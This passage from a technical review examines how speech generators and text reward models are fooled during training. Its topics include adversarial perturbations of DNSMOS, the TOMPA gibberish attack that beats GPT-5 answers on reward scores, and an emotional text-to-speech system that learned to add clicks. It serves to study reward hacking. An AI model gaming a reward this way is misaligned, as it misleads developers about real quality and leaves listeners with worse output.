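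Klement and colleagues call the perturbation barely perceptible and the new scores perceptually meaningless, but they report no listening test of the altered clips. A cap of 0.01 does not guarantee that a change is hard to hear, especially in a quiet recording. The unchanged token error rate and F1 show that the perturbation preserved the words and timing of the speech, but they do not measure whether it added a faint hiss.

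### The score that stayed at 3.33

The P.808 column is the most informative in the table. P.808 is the original, single-score DNSMOS, which estimates much the same thing as the attacked version. If the perturbation had improved the speech, P.808 should have risen too, but it stayed at 3.33 under every attack, even when the other DNSMOS score rose by 1.35.

P.808 could be just as easy to fool as the attacked network if the perturbation followed P.808's own gradient. This perturbation followed the other network's gradient, so its effect on P.808 is much like that of random signs, which moved the score by only 0.005 in the worked example. The column therefore shows that the gain is specific to the attacked network and doesn't reflect better speech, but it doesn't show that P.808 is more robust.

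Ochiai and colleagues found the same pattern with a wider set of predictors. When they raised the scores of their four predictors together, the score from an omitted fifth, Distill-MOS, rose or fell by at most 0.03 points, even though the four networks had different designs and training data. When they optimised for DNSMOS alone on one system, the DNSMOS score rose by as much as 0.88, while NISQA fell by 0.11 and SCOREQ by 0.17.

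### A suspicion about the leaderboard

Klement and colleagues looked into the attack because of the scores on the contest's public leaderboard. Clean studio recordings from VCTK, a widely used collection, score only about 3.2 on DNSMOS. Several entries scored more than 3.5, even though their audio was a single voice extracted from a noisy conversation recorded at a distance.

Many teams train their systems to raise scores on the same measures the contest uses. Klement and colleagues argue that a large enough network trained this way could learn to add the perturbation to its own output, with no separate attack. They suspect that some teams "may have unintentionally performed such an adversarial attack". They treat their clip-by-clip attack as an upper bound on what such training could achieve.

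They only suspect this, and the evidence in their report is mixed. A score above 3.5 is not proof by itself, because the unaltered clip in Lin and colleagues' example scored 3.73. Klement and colleagues had also used both measures in the later stages of training their system, with a small weight of 0.01 on the DNSMOS loss. When they repeated the training without either measure, the DNSMOS score rose slightly, from 2.84 to 2.89, so training on DNSMOS at that weight had not inflated the score.

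The speaker similarity scores support the suspicion better. Similarity was 0.55 with the two extra losses and 0.47 without them, but Klement and colleagues heard no significant difference in the speaker's identity when they listened to a few examples from each system. When they gave similarity too much weight, the system began to produce sounds resembling the target speaker's voice in passages that contained only noise.

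The organisers' analysis supports part of the suspicion. Wang and colleagues found several entries with high overall DNSMOS scores but no comparable gain in P.808. They also collected listeners' ratings of the five best entries in each track. In the track for offline systems, which can use the whole recording, the overall DNSMOS score correlated with those ratings at only 0.18, compared with 0.47 for P.808. The organisers based the final ranking on P.808 instead because they concluded that entrants had over-optimised the overall score. Klement and colleagues came first in the offline track under that ranking.

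This makes it likely that some of the high scores were inflated, but it doesn't show that networks had learned to attack DNSMOS by themselves. The entrants' reports describe other ways to raise a score, such as producing two versions of an output and submitting the one that scored higher on an automatic measure. The organisers write that in one extreme case the method was an adversarial perturbation of the waveform. P.808 may have had a higher correlation because it is a better predictor for this kind of audio, or because the entrants had been optimising a different score.

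## How a fooled reward resembles and differs from a fooled classifier

Most of what researchers know about adversarial examples comes from studying classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A quality predictor outputs a score instead. The explanations for why classifiers fail still partly apply to it, but they have different implications for how easily a generator would come across an undeserved reward.

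### Explanations from image and speech recognition

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". They took a picture *x* that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong class *l*, and searched for the smallest change *r* that made the network output *l*:

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *C*(*x* + *r*) = *l*

where *C*(*x*) is the network's answer and ‖*r*‖ is the size of the change. The search worked on every picture and every network they tried, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. Random noise did much less harm. On handwritten digits, noise about 16 times as strong as the adversarial change made the digits hardly readable for people, but a network still got half of them right. With the adversarial change, it got none right.

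Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit. If a reward model's errors are like that, a generator that tries out variations and keeps the better ones should seldom find them, but a generator trained with the reward model's gradients would be more likely to.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the errors fill broad regions instead. In their view, networks respond almost linearly to their input, so many tiny changes add up, as in the worked example with 64,000 samples. The direction of the change then matters more than the starting point. To test this, they changed every pixel by the same amount in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence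 of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers.

If a reward model responded linearly, a generator could learn one small change and use it to raise the scores of many clips. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes the equivalent for image classifiers, a single faint pattern that makes a network misclassify most natural images when added to them. The same pattern also works on other networks.

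Linearity explains at most part of why small changes fool a network. A common type of network is made of linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a line in the adversarial direction crosses more pieces than a line in a random direction, the opposite of what we would expect if linearity were the explanation. In speech recognition, Carlini and Wagner found that changing the audio in a single step could make the transcript wrong but could not produce a transcript they chose. The step's direction soon stopped helping, so they used up to 5,000 small steps. Training a generator also takes many small steps, so the failure of single-step attacks does not protect a reward model.

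Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks go wrong because they rely on patterns that really do predict the right answer but mean nothing to people. Let the correct label *y* be +1 or −1, and let a feature *φ* be any number that a network could compute from the input. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

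*E*[ *y* · *φ*(*x*) ] > 0

It is also non-robust if an adversary who may slightly alter each input can turn that agreement into disagreement:

*E*[ min over *δ* of *y* · *φ*(*x* + *δ*) ] < 0

To test whether such features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture until a standard network put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that looked like a cat might be labelled "dog". They trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones from ten classes, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The new network was right 63.3 per cent of the time when the wrong labels were random. It was still right 43.7 per cent of the time when every class had one fixed wrong label, so that relying on the visible content would consistently lead the network to the wrong answer.

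A quality predictor could learn features of this kind. Suppose the best systems in a listening test all used a vocoder that leaves a faint trace at high frequencies. Scoring clips with the trace higher would make a predictor trained on the ratings more accurate, including on new clips from the same systems. But a generator could then learn to raise its score by adding the trace to poor speech without improving the quality. Collecting more ratings for those systems would not help, because the trace would still predict high ratings.

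The evidence from speech gives this account little support so far. Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples for one network often fool another because both have learned the same features. But Klement and colleagues' attacks on DNSMOS did not change the scores from its older version, and the perturbations that Ochiai and colleagues aimed at four predictors barely changed the scores from a fifth. Those perturbations may have exploited quirks of particular networks. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples arise in other ways, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their interpretation. Repeating Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with speech would test the account directly. Researchers would alter poor recordings until a predictor rated them highly, train a new predictor on the altered recordings and their undeserved scores, and check whether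 it could predict listeners' ratings of ordinary recordings.

### Comparing an attack with training

| | Attack on a classifier | Training against a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The input crosses a decision boundary | The score rises by any amount |
| Errors that matter | Any wrong class, or one chosen class | Only scores that are too high |
| Limit on the change | Usually a fixed maximum size | None on the audio itself |
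| Source of the search | A person who wants the network to fail | An optimiser, run by a developer who wants it to work |
| Result | One altered input | A generator that makes the change in many outputs |

An attack on a classifier can keep the perturbation small by stopping at the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner's first attack maximised the probability of the chosen sentence. If the target was "ABCD" and the recogniser already output "ABCX", the attack would keep making the "A" more like an "A", although only the last letter needed to change. They replaced this with a loss that drops to zero for each letter once it is more probable than any other, and gave each letter its own weight. The average perturbation fell from −31 to −38 dB, cutting its amplitude by more than half, though the new attack worked reliably only against a simpler method of turning the recogniser's output into text.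 A reward that is a probability has no such cut-off, so the generator still gains by changing the audio after the recogniser has the words right.

A predictor's average accuracy is a poor guide to its safety as a reward. Its errors may cancel out over ordinary clips, but training selects the clips that it overrates. A reward model that gave low scores to anything unfamiliar would be hard to exploit, even if it often underrated good clips. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a similar kind of classifier, a radial basis function network, which is confident only near patterns it has learned. Adversarial digits still caused errors, but the network's average confidence in those errors was 1.2 per cent. However, such networks cope poorly with normal variation.

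The size limit is only one way to keep people from noticing an attack. An adversarial perturbation can be audible, and it can come from a trained generator. In *Generate (non-software) Bugs to Fool Classifiers*, Yakura, Akimoto and Sakuma (2019) trained a network to produce birdsong that made a speech-command classifier output "stop" when added to a recording of "yes" or "no". They played one altered "yes" and one altered "no" to 25 people. All of them wrote down the original words, six mentioned birds, and nobody found the clips suspicious.

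Reward training usually restrains the model with a penalty like the *β*·*D* term, which Du and colleagues also use. This penalty does not directly limit how different the speech sounds.

An attacker starts from a particular recording, so the perturbation is the altered version minus the original. Text-to-speech has no original, and the closest substitute is a clip that the same generator made before it was trained on the reward. But two readings of a sentence can differ in timing and pitch throughout, so subtracting one from the other isn't useful. The only way to find out whether the new reading deserves its higher score is to judge whether it is better.

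### When the correct answer changes too

A picture of a cat still shows a cat after someone adds faint noise to it. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that tiny changes do not normally alter what a picture shows. An attacker who makes such a change therefore already knows the correct label for the altered picture, because it is the same as the original's.

Speech quality is different because noise is part of what it measures. Huang and Toda point out that attacks on speech recognisers try to leave the words as they were, and attacks on speaker recognisers the speaker's identity. Small changes to a waveform rarely affect either, but they can easily affect quality. With *g* for the predicted score and *f* for listeners' rating, the error that a perturbation causes is

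[ *g*(*x* + *δ*) − *g*(*x*) ] − [ *f*(*x* + *δ*) − *f*(*x*) ]

A small change to a cat image doesn't change its correct label, so any change in the classifier's answer is an error. A small change to audio may change its actual quality, so someone has to measure that difference to determine how much of the change in a quality predictor's score is an error.

Huang and Toda tried to lower the UTMOS score of speech without lowering its quality. Their mildest attack on the waveform reduced the average score from 4.30 to 3.12, a fall of 1.18 points. The average rating from 14 listeners also fell, from 4.46 to 3.61, or 0.85 points, so only about 0.33 points of the fall in UTMOS were an error. If we had assumed that quality stayed the same, as we assume that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, we would have counted all 1.18 points as an error.

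Another attack altered the codec latent, the compact numerical representation from which a neural audio codec rebuilds a waveform. It lowered the UTMOS score by 2.29 points and the listeners' rating by 0.96, so UTMOS overstated the drop by about 1.33 points. A UTMOS point and a listener's point are only roughly equivalent, but the gap is clearly much larger. None of the attacks in the listening test preserved quality completely.

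Training a speech generator pushes its reward scores up, and a small change to the audio may deserve its higher score. Removing a faint hiss, for example, changes each sample only slightly, yet listeners may well prefer the result. Speech enhancement often consists of such changes. A cat classifier can safely ignore faint noise, but a speech quality predictor can't. If it ignored every small change, it would be immune to many attacks but couldn't tell a clean recording from a slightly noisy one.

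The same difficulty affects adversarial training, which needs a correct label for every altered input. An altered picture of a cat keeps the label "cat", which one look can usually confirm, while an altered recording may need a new listening test. Small effects take many ratings to measure. If ratings of a clip have a standard deviation of about one point, measuring the change in its average rating with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 800 ratings of each version.

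An inaudible change cannot move listeners' rating, so any change it causes in the predicted score is an error. An audible change can move both, and the error can be larger than the change in the predicted score. If the predicted score rises by 0.5 while listeners' rating falls by 0.5, the reward is inflated by a full point.

How much the audio can change before the correct score changes depends on what the reward measures. Rewards for intelligibility and speaker similarity are more like the cat classifier than quality predictors are, because the audio can change more before the correct score does. Emotion rewards are harder to place, because a slight tremor may be what makes a voice sound afraid.

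Even for pictures, the correct label is not completely fixed. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations from several networks and found recognisable shapes in them, such as a frog. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people agreed with a network's labels for adversarial images well above chance. The contrast with speech is therefore less absolute, but it remains, because a faint hiss makes a recording worse while a picture of a cat with a faint frog-like pattern still shows a cat.

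### Is reward hacking an adversarial attack?

The argument that it is has four premises:

1. An adversarial example is an input that an optimiser has found because a network gives a wrong output for it.
2. A reward model gives a wrong output when its score is higher than listeners' judgement warrants.
3. Training a generator to raise a score is a search over inputs to the reward model.
4. A generator that hacks its reward has found inputs that the reward model overrates.

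If all four are true, the generator's outputs are adversarial examples and training is the attack that found them.

The match is closest when the reward is the log-probability of an emotion. A classic targeted attack takes a recording *x* and looks for a perturbation *δ* that minimises

−log *P*(angry | *x* + *δ*) + *c* · size(*δ*)

Training looks for generator parameters *θ* that maximise

log *P*(angry | *G*(*θ*)) − *β*·*D*

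where *G*(*θ*) is the generated speech. Reversing the sign of the second expression gives the first, with the generator's parameters in place of the perturbation and *D* in place of its size. In their work on emotional text-to-speech, Wang and colleagues define the reward as the negative of an emotion recogniser's loss, which in its plain form is this log-probability. Du and colleagues add up log-probabilities for several labels. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025), which introduced the method that both groups use, rewards the log-probability of the correct text, as Carlini and Wagner's first attack did for a false one.

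Training the generator also uses the gradient an attacker would calculate, which measures how the reward changes with the speech. By the chain rule, the gradient that updates the generator is this gradient multiplied by how the speech changes with the generator's parameters.

Attacking a classifier and training a generator can have different results even when the objective is the same. An attacker who makes only inaudible changes to a calm recording cannot make it sound angry, so the classifier is wrong if it answers "angry". A generator asked for angry speech can raise the probability of that answer by sounding angry. Training becomes an attack only when the probability rises and listeners don't hear the anger. The fourth premise therefore has to be checked for each system, because it doesn't follow from the formula.

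One objection to the first premise is that many definitions of an adversarial example require it to be close to a natural input. But closeness matters mainly because it guarantees that the correct answer hasn't changed, and that guarantee is unnecessary if listeners supply the correct answer. Dropping the requirement does make the definition very broad, since it would then cover almost any error that an optimiser finds. For example, reward models for text tend to overrate long answers, so a chatbot that learned to ramble would count as having attacked its reward model.

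*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raises a difficulty for the third premise. It lists adversarial inputs as a possible cause of reward hacking, but notes that a trained agent usually can't feed the reward model arbitrary inputs. A robot, for instance, would have to arrange real objects in front of a camera. This obstacle is smaller for speech generators because their output is the reward model's input. An enhancement network that outputs a waveform can in principle set every sample. CosyVoice 3's language model can't set individual samples, since it chooses only 25 tokens a second, but it still controls its reward networks' input directly because they take those same tokens as input.

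No one intends an attack, but the optimiser's calculations don't depend on anyone's intentions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* reproduces an experiment in which a program learned to play an Atari game by maximising the output of a fixed reward model. The reward model's estimate of the program's performance kept rising while the program's actual game score fell sharply.

The argument does not hold for rewards that are merely incomplete. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, traces reward hacking to the difficulty of writing a reward that captures everything the developer wants. In this wider sense, Shin and colleagues' monotone Korean system was reward hacking. But it apparently involved no adversarial example, and a recogniser that no one could fool would have encouraged the same monotone speech.

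The argument also does not cover reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the code or data that produce its reward. It holds for rewards that are fooled rather than tampered with, if one accepts the broad definition.

### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Work on text provides the clearest example of a reward model fooled by inputs unlike anything natural. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked reward models that score a chatbot's answers in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Their main target ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of such models.

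TOMPA trains a second language model to write the attacks. Because a language model normally writes fluent text, it would be unlikely to explore gibberish, so TOMPA replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with another from a fixed random table before the text reaches the reward model. In each round, the attacking model writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The attack is black-box, meaning it uses only the reward model's scores, and it has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

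Zhang and colleagues compared the results with answers written by GPT-5 to 100 prompts:

| Text | Average score | Responses that beat GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Scrambled text before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled text after training | 43.78 | 100% |

One prompt was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The trained model's response repeated strings such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story. The attack also worked on a reward model built on a different language model, where 92.9 per cent of the scrambled responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers.

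The text reward model gives random tokens low scores, so it does not reward nonsense in general. In this respect it does better than a digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues tested in 2014, which confidently identified a digit in about 98 per cent of pure random noise inputs. But training still found particular nonsense that the reward model scores too highly.

The high score can depend on quite specific nonsense. In a variant of the attack with a different scrambling method, Zhang and colleagues scored shortened versions of the responses. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7, well below GPT-5's average, while the full 2,048 scored more than 30. If the score built up linearly, it would not jump this much over the last 256 tokens.

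Speech recognisers have a similar weakness. Carlini and Wagner perturbed five-second clips of classical music so that a recogniser transcribed them as sentences of their choice. The perturbations averaged −20 dB. A reward based on that recogniser could be high for a clip that contains no speech.

TOMPA shows that high-scoring gibberish exists and that an optimiser can find it from scores alone. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it, because the scrambling is designed to move the search away from natural language, and developers usually add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. However, ordinary-looking text can also fool a reward model. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) examined reward models that score the steps of a written argument. Models trained on their feedback reached near-perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated, and part of the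 gain in score came from changes in style rather than better reasoning.

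## How training finds these changes without an attacker

The gibberish in the last example came from a search built to fool a reward model. Developers who train a speech generator want to avoid fooling the reward model, but their training procedure also searches for whatever raises the score. It can use the reward model's gradient to work out how the speech should change, or it can have the generator produce several outputs and make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

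### Using the reward model's gradient

Differentiable reward optimisation (DiffRO), the method behind CosyVoice 3's reward training, uses the gradient. A language model turns text into speech tokens, and a reward model scores the tokens. In their work on emotional speech, Wang and colleagues write the gradient that updates the language model as

∂*R*/∂*θ* = ∂*R*/∂*τ* · ∂*τ*/∂*θ*

where *R* is the reward, *τ* is the sequence of tokens and *θ* stands for the language model's parameters.

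The second factor, how the tokens respond to the parameters, causes a difficulty. At each step the language model gives every possible token a probability, and the system draws one at random. A slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn token as it was, so the slope is zero and the gradient stops there. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* gets round this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax:

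1. Add a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, picking the token with the highest total is the same as drawing a token according to its probability.
2. Instead of picking the highest total, turn all the totals into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to exp(total / *T*).
3. Give the reward model the weighted mixture of tokens.

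If three tokens have totals of 2, 1 and 0 and the constant *T* is 0.5, their weights are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The mixture is close to the token with the highest total, but its weights change smoothly with the probabilities, so the gradient can pass through it.

DiffRO's reward model is a speech recogniser that takes tokens as input, with extra outputs for emotion, quality and other attributes. Its developers trained it on more than 13,000 hours of speech with attribute labels from existing networks, so it learned to predict quality from another predictor's scores rather than from listeners' ratings. With the recognition reward alone, training on 10,000 texts cut the error rate of CosyVoice 2, the predecessor of CosyVoice 3, from 1.56 to 0.78 per cent on a Chinese test.

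### Favouring the better-scored outputs

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs only the scores. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, applied it in these steps:

1. The language model produces eight token sequences for the same text.
2. The later stages turn each sequence into audio, and a speech recogniser supplies a score for each.
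3. The procedure subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's advantage.
4. It makes the tokens in outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those in outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a quality predictor scores four readings of a sentence, and only the last contains a click. The mean is 3.25 and the standard deviation is 0.15:

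| Output | Score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | −0.15 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 3.2 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 3.2 | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| 4 (with a click) | 3.5 | +0.25 | +1.67 |

Every token in the fourth output gets the same advantage, +1.67, because the score is for the whole clip. This update encourages the clip's pitch and pauses as much as its click. Over many texts, pitches and pauses that don't affect the score appear as often in low-scoring outputs as in high-scoring ones, so their effects roughly cancel. If clicks reliably raise the score, repeated updates make the model more likely to produce them.

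The size of the lead hardly matters. Scores of 3.21, 3.22, 3.22 and 3.25 would give exactly the same advantages. If one output in a group of *G* scores higher than the rest and the rest are tied, its advantage is always √(*G* − 1), or 2.65 in a group of eight.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage and blame it for reward hacking in image generators. In one of their runs, the scores kept rising while the pictures turned unnaturally dark. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a similar result for language models that carry out tasks. When every attempt in a group fails, tiny differences in an added reward grow into full-sized advantages.

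Speech may be especially prone to this. Du and colleagues note that different token sequences for the same text tend to produce very similar voices. If the scores for these outputs are also close, a quirk of the reward model can easily decide which one wins.

### What each method can find, and how fast

The gradient from a single output shows how to change every token at once, and it can point towards sounds the generator has never made. Sampling gives much less information. In the earlier example with 64,000 audio samples, following the gradient moved the score about 250 times as far as random changes did.

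Alavi and Williamson ran into this limit when they used GRPO to train a network to attack quality predictors through a codec latent with 128 channels. The network learned when it chose one offset per channel for the whole recording (128 numbers), but not when it chose new offsets for each of the 75 frames in a second (28,800 numbers for a three-second clip). Against the predictor SSL-MOS, a gradient attack on the waveform succeeded on nearly every clip, while the GRPO attack succeeded on about 23 per cent. Alavi and Williamson warn against comparing these rates directly, because they checked the two kinds of attack against different references.

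Training can reinforce only what the model samples. If one output in 1,000 contains a click, a group of eight outputs will include a click for about one text in 125. The output with the click can receive a large advantage, which makes clicks more common, so later groups include them more often. Clicks would therefore spread slowly at first and then quickly.

The amount of randomness therefore matters. A flow-matching model normally adds no randomness after its starting noise, so Wang and colleagues add fresh noise during two of the early steps in FlowTTS-GRPO. When they trained on speaker similarity alone, the reward rose steadily with a noise level of 0.5 but fluctuated without lasting gain at 0.1.

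Sampling works with rewards that have no gradient. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026), for instance, rewards an expressive style but sets the reward to zero if a clip's character error rate exceeds a limit, so the generator gets no reward for expressive gibberish. Sampling can also score finished audio without calculating gradients through the stages that produced it.

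*Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DiffRO and GRPO on CosyVoice 2 with a recognition reward. DiffRO cut the error rate on a Chinese test from 4.28 to 3.42 per cent, and GRPO cut it to 3.71. Both did better than the original system for the first 1,000 steps. After about 1,500 steps, GRPO got worse quickly, while DiffRO stayed stable.

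Wang and colleagues argue that, in emotional speech, DiffRO's exact gradient amplifies any flaw in the reward model and can quickly lead the generator to exploit it, whereas GRPO only estimates a direction. This is plausible, and their DiffRO system did learn to add clicks, but they didn't train a GRPO system for comparison. The deterioration under GRPO suggests that the less exact method isn't automatically safer, but it doesn't refute their argument, because it concerns recognition errors, which need not come from a fooled reward model.

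### A habit and a single perturbation

An attack computes a new perturbation for each recording, while training fits one set of parameters to all texts. The generator's average score with shared parameters can't exceed its average with parameters fitted separately to each text. If the change that raises the score differs from clip to clip in a way that can't be predicted from the network's input, the updates from different clips cancel.

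Changes that help in many clips survive this averaging, which is some reason to expect changes learned in training to be simpler than computed perturbations, and often easier to hear. For example, Gao and colleagues at Alibaba mention that systems trained to score well with a recogniser tend to speak more slowly. They countered this with a reward that penalises outputs whose length is far from the group's median.

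*Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes similar behavior in a GRPO system that learned from experts who speak slowly to older adults. When the reward model was trained only on the experts' recordings, the system drew out its speech and added too many pauses. Older listeners gave it one of the lowest MOS ratings of the systems compared.

An enhancement network that turns one waveform into another has more freedom, and could in principle compute a different faint perturbation for each recording, as the MERL team suspected some contest entries had learned to do. But coarse control can be enough to raise a score. The network that Alavi and Williamson trained to raise its SSL-MOS score could only turn 32 frequency bands up or down in each frame. After 2,500 training steps, the adjustments it had learned still raised the average score on 824 test recordings, whereas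 an attacker would normally have to run a new optimisation for each one.

### The price of drifting

In the *β*·*D* penalty that restrains a generator during reward training, *D* is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each token position it is the sum, over all possible tokens, of

*p*(new) · log( *p*(new) / *p*(old) )

where *p*(old) is the token's probability before reward training and *p*(new) is its probability now. The sum is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart.

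A modest change in the penalty weight, *β*, can turn a rare fault into a common one. Suppose that a click depends on one token choice, that the original model made this choice once in 1,000 outputs, and that a click adds a third of a point to the score. The objective is then highest when the odds of a click are exp(gain / *β*) times the original odds. With *β* = 0.1, the value in the experiments with DiffRO and in those of Liu and colleagues, the odds rise 28-fold and 2.7 per cent of outputs contain a click. With *β* = 0.05, the odds rise nearly 800-fold and 44 per cent of outputs contain one.

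In GRPO, the same *β* restrains the model less when the scores are close together, because the penalty is weighed against the normalised advantage rather than the raw score. With a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the earlier example, normalising makes the gain nearly seven times larger relative to the penalty.

The KL penalty doesn't measure the sound itself, so a click that takes one unusual token can increase it only slightly, while better intonation throughout a sentence may alter many tokens and increase it much more. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the same point about text in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where they noted that a very small but well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially with little increase in KL divergence.

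That work, from OpenAI, is the standard reference on what happens when training pushes a learned reward too far. Measuring this with people would have taken a great many judgements, so a large reward model played the part of the human judges. It labelled pairs of texts, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and language models trained against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, and it followed the formula

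true score = *d* · ( *a* − *b* · log *d* )

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), and training beyond that point makes the text worse by the large model's standard. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that the KL penalty did not change the true score at a given distance from the starting model. Its effect was like that of stopping the training early. They caution that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

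*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges the outputs. In speech, the GRPO run that improved for 1,000 steps and then deteriorated followed the same general pattern. Testing the formula properly for speech would require listeners' ratings from many points in a single run.

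### When the change gets lost on the way to the listener

A generator can maximize its reward and still sound much as it did before. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* shows this in an experiment on controlling speech quality. The reward was the log-probability that the reward model gave to a chosen quality level, so a target of 2 trained the language model to produce speech that would score badly. Training updated only the language model and left the decoder (the flow-matching model and the vocoder) unchanged.

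| Target | Reward model's score for the tokens | DNSMOS score for the finished audio | Reward model's score for the re-encoded audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original system) | 3.82 | 3.84 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 3.77 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
| 4 | 3.96 | 3.86 | 3.92 |

With a target of 2, the score for the tokens fell by 1.62 points, but DNSMOS fell by only 0.07. According to the paper, this happened because the language model had learned to produce noisy tokens and the decoder, trained on clean audio, removed the noise.

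The last column supports this. It shows the same reward model's score after the researchers turned the finished audio back into tokens. This score fell by 0.41 points, about a quarter of the original drop. If the reward model and DNSMOS had merely disagreed about the same sound, this score should still have been near 2.20, so most of the change must have disappeared between the tokens and the audio. Some of it survived, and without a listening test we can't tell whether people would have noticed.

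The experiment lowers a score, while reward training normally raises one. The row with a target of 4 is closer to normal practice, but the original system already scored 3.82, which left little room to improve. If a decoder filtered out upward changes in the same way, developers would see the reward rise while listeners heard no difference. This would still be reward inflation, and the training would be wasted, but the speech would not get worse.

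How much a decoder protects listeners depends partly on what information the tokens carry. *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 25 tokens a second, each chosen from 6,561, can carry at most about 317 bits a second. A 16 kHz waveform with 16 bits per sample carries 256,000 bits a second. The language model therefore can't specify a faint perturbation sample by sample, and the decoder fills in most of the detail from what it learned about real speech.

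Words, timing and vocal sounds do reach the finished speech, because the tokens are designed to encode them. CosyVoice 2, trained with DiffRO to express emotions, learned to add audible laughter, sobs and breaths. A long pause or a click could reach the speech in the same way. Some systems use acoustic tokens, which carry much finer detail, and a codec decoder turns these directly into a waveform. This kind of decoder probably filters out less.

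The changes that training produces also depend on whether the reward model scores tokens or finished audio. If it scores tokens, it can reward a change that the decoder then removes. Scoring finished audio gives no reward for such a change, so training favours changes that survive decoding.

The protection is weaker still if the decoder also learns from the reward. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to CosyVoice 3 in which the language model learns first, through GRPO combined with DiffRO, from rewards computed before the decoder runs. The decoder's flow-matching model then learns through GRPO from a reward that includes the DNSMOS score of the finished audio, so it can learn to produce whatever DNSMOS overrates.

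This system also gives the flow-matching model the language model's internal state instead of the tokens. That state is a list of continuous numbers, which can carry far more detail than the tokens. The recognition reward still depends on the tokens, so a change in the internal state could alter the sound without affecting that reward.

The speech doesn't necessarily suffer. In July 2026 the system ranked first on a public leaderboard based on blind comparisons by listeners, although its lead over the runner-up was within the margin of error. The ranking covers the whole system, so we can't tell from it whether the DNSMOS reward helped, had no effect, or did damage that other improvements outweighed.

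## Emotional text-to-speech: a reward fooled by clicks and plosives

*RRPO* (Robust Reward Policy Optimization), a December 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, compares four versions of the same emotional text-to-speech generator, which isolates the effect of the reward better than a leaderboard can. The paper reports that a generator trained on an emotion reward learned to add mouth clicks and harsh plosives to its speech. The researchers then tried to make the reward model harder to fool and trained the generator again. Two of them, Changfeng Gao and Zhihao Du, also helped develop DiffRO, the training method that produced the clicks.

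### How the clicks arose

Wang and colleagues started with CosyVoice 2 and wanted it to speak Mandarin in one man's voice and to sound angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful on request. They had 10,000 recordings of him, each with an emotion label from a human annotator. They trained one version of the system to imitate these recordings (supervised fine-tuning) and another with DiffRO, which passed an emotion recogniser's gradient back to the language model.

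According to *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system*, the reward model was trained on emotion labels from emotion2vec, an existing emotion recogniser. DiffRO's results were also tested with emotion2vec, which recognised 76 per cent of the Chinese clips meant to be sad as sad, up from 52 per cent. If emotion2vec gives too much weight to an irrelevant sound, the reward model can learn the same error, and this test would count it as success.

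Wang and colleagues don't explain why a click should raise an emotion score. The recogniser may rely heavily on short bursts of vocal noise. DiffRO had already led CosyVoice 2 to produce laughs, sobs and audible breaths, which do express emotion. An angry speaker may also release a *p* or a *t* with more force than a calm one. If so, a generator could get a similar reward with a click or an exaggerated plosive.

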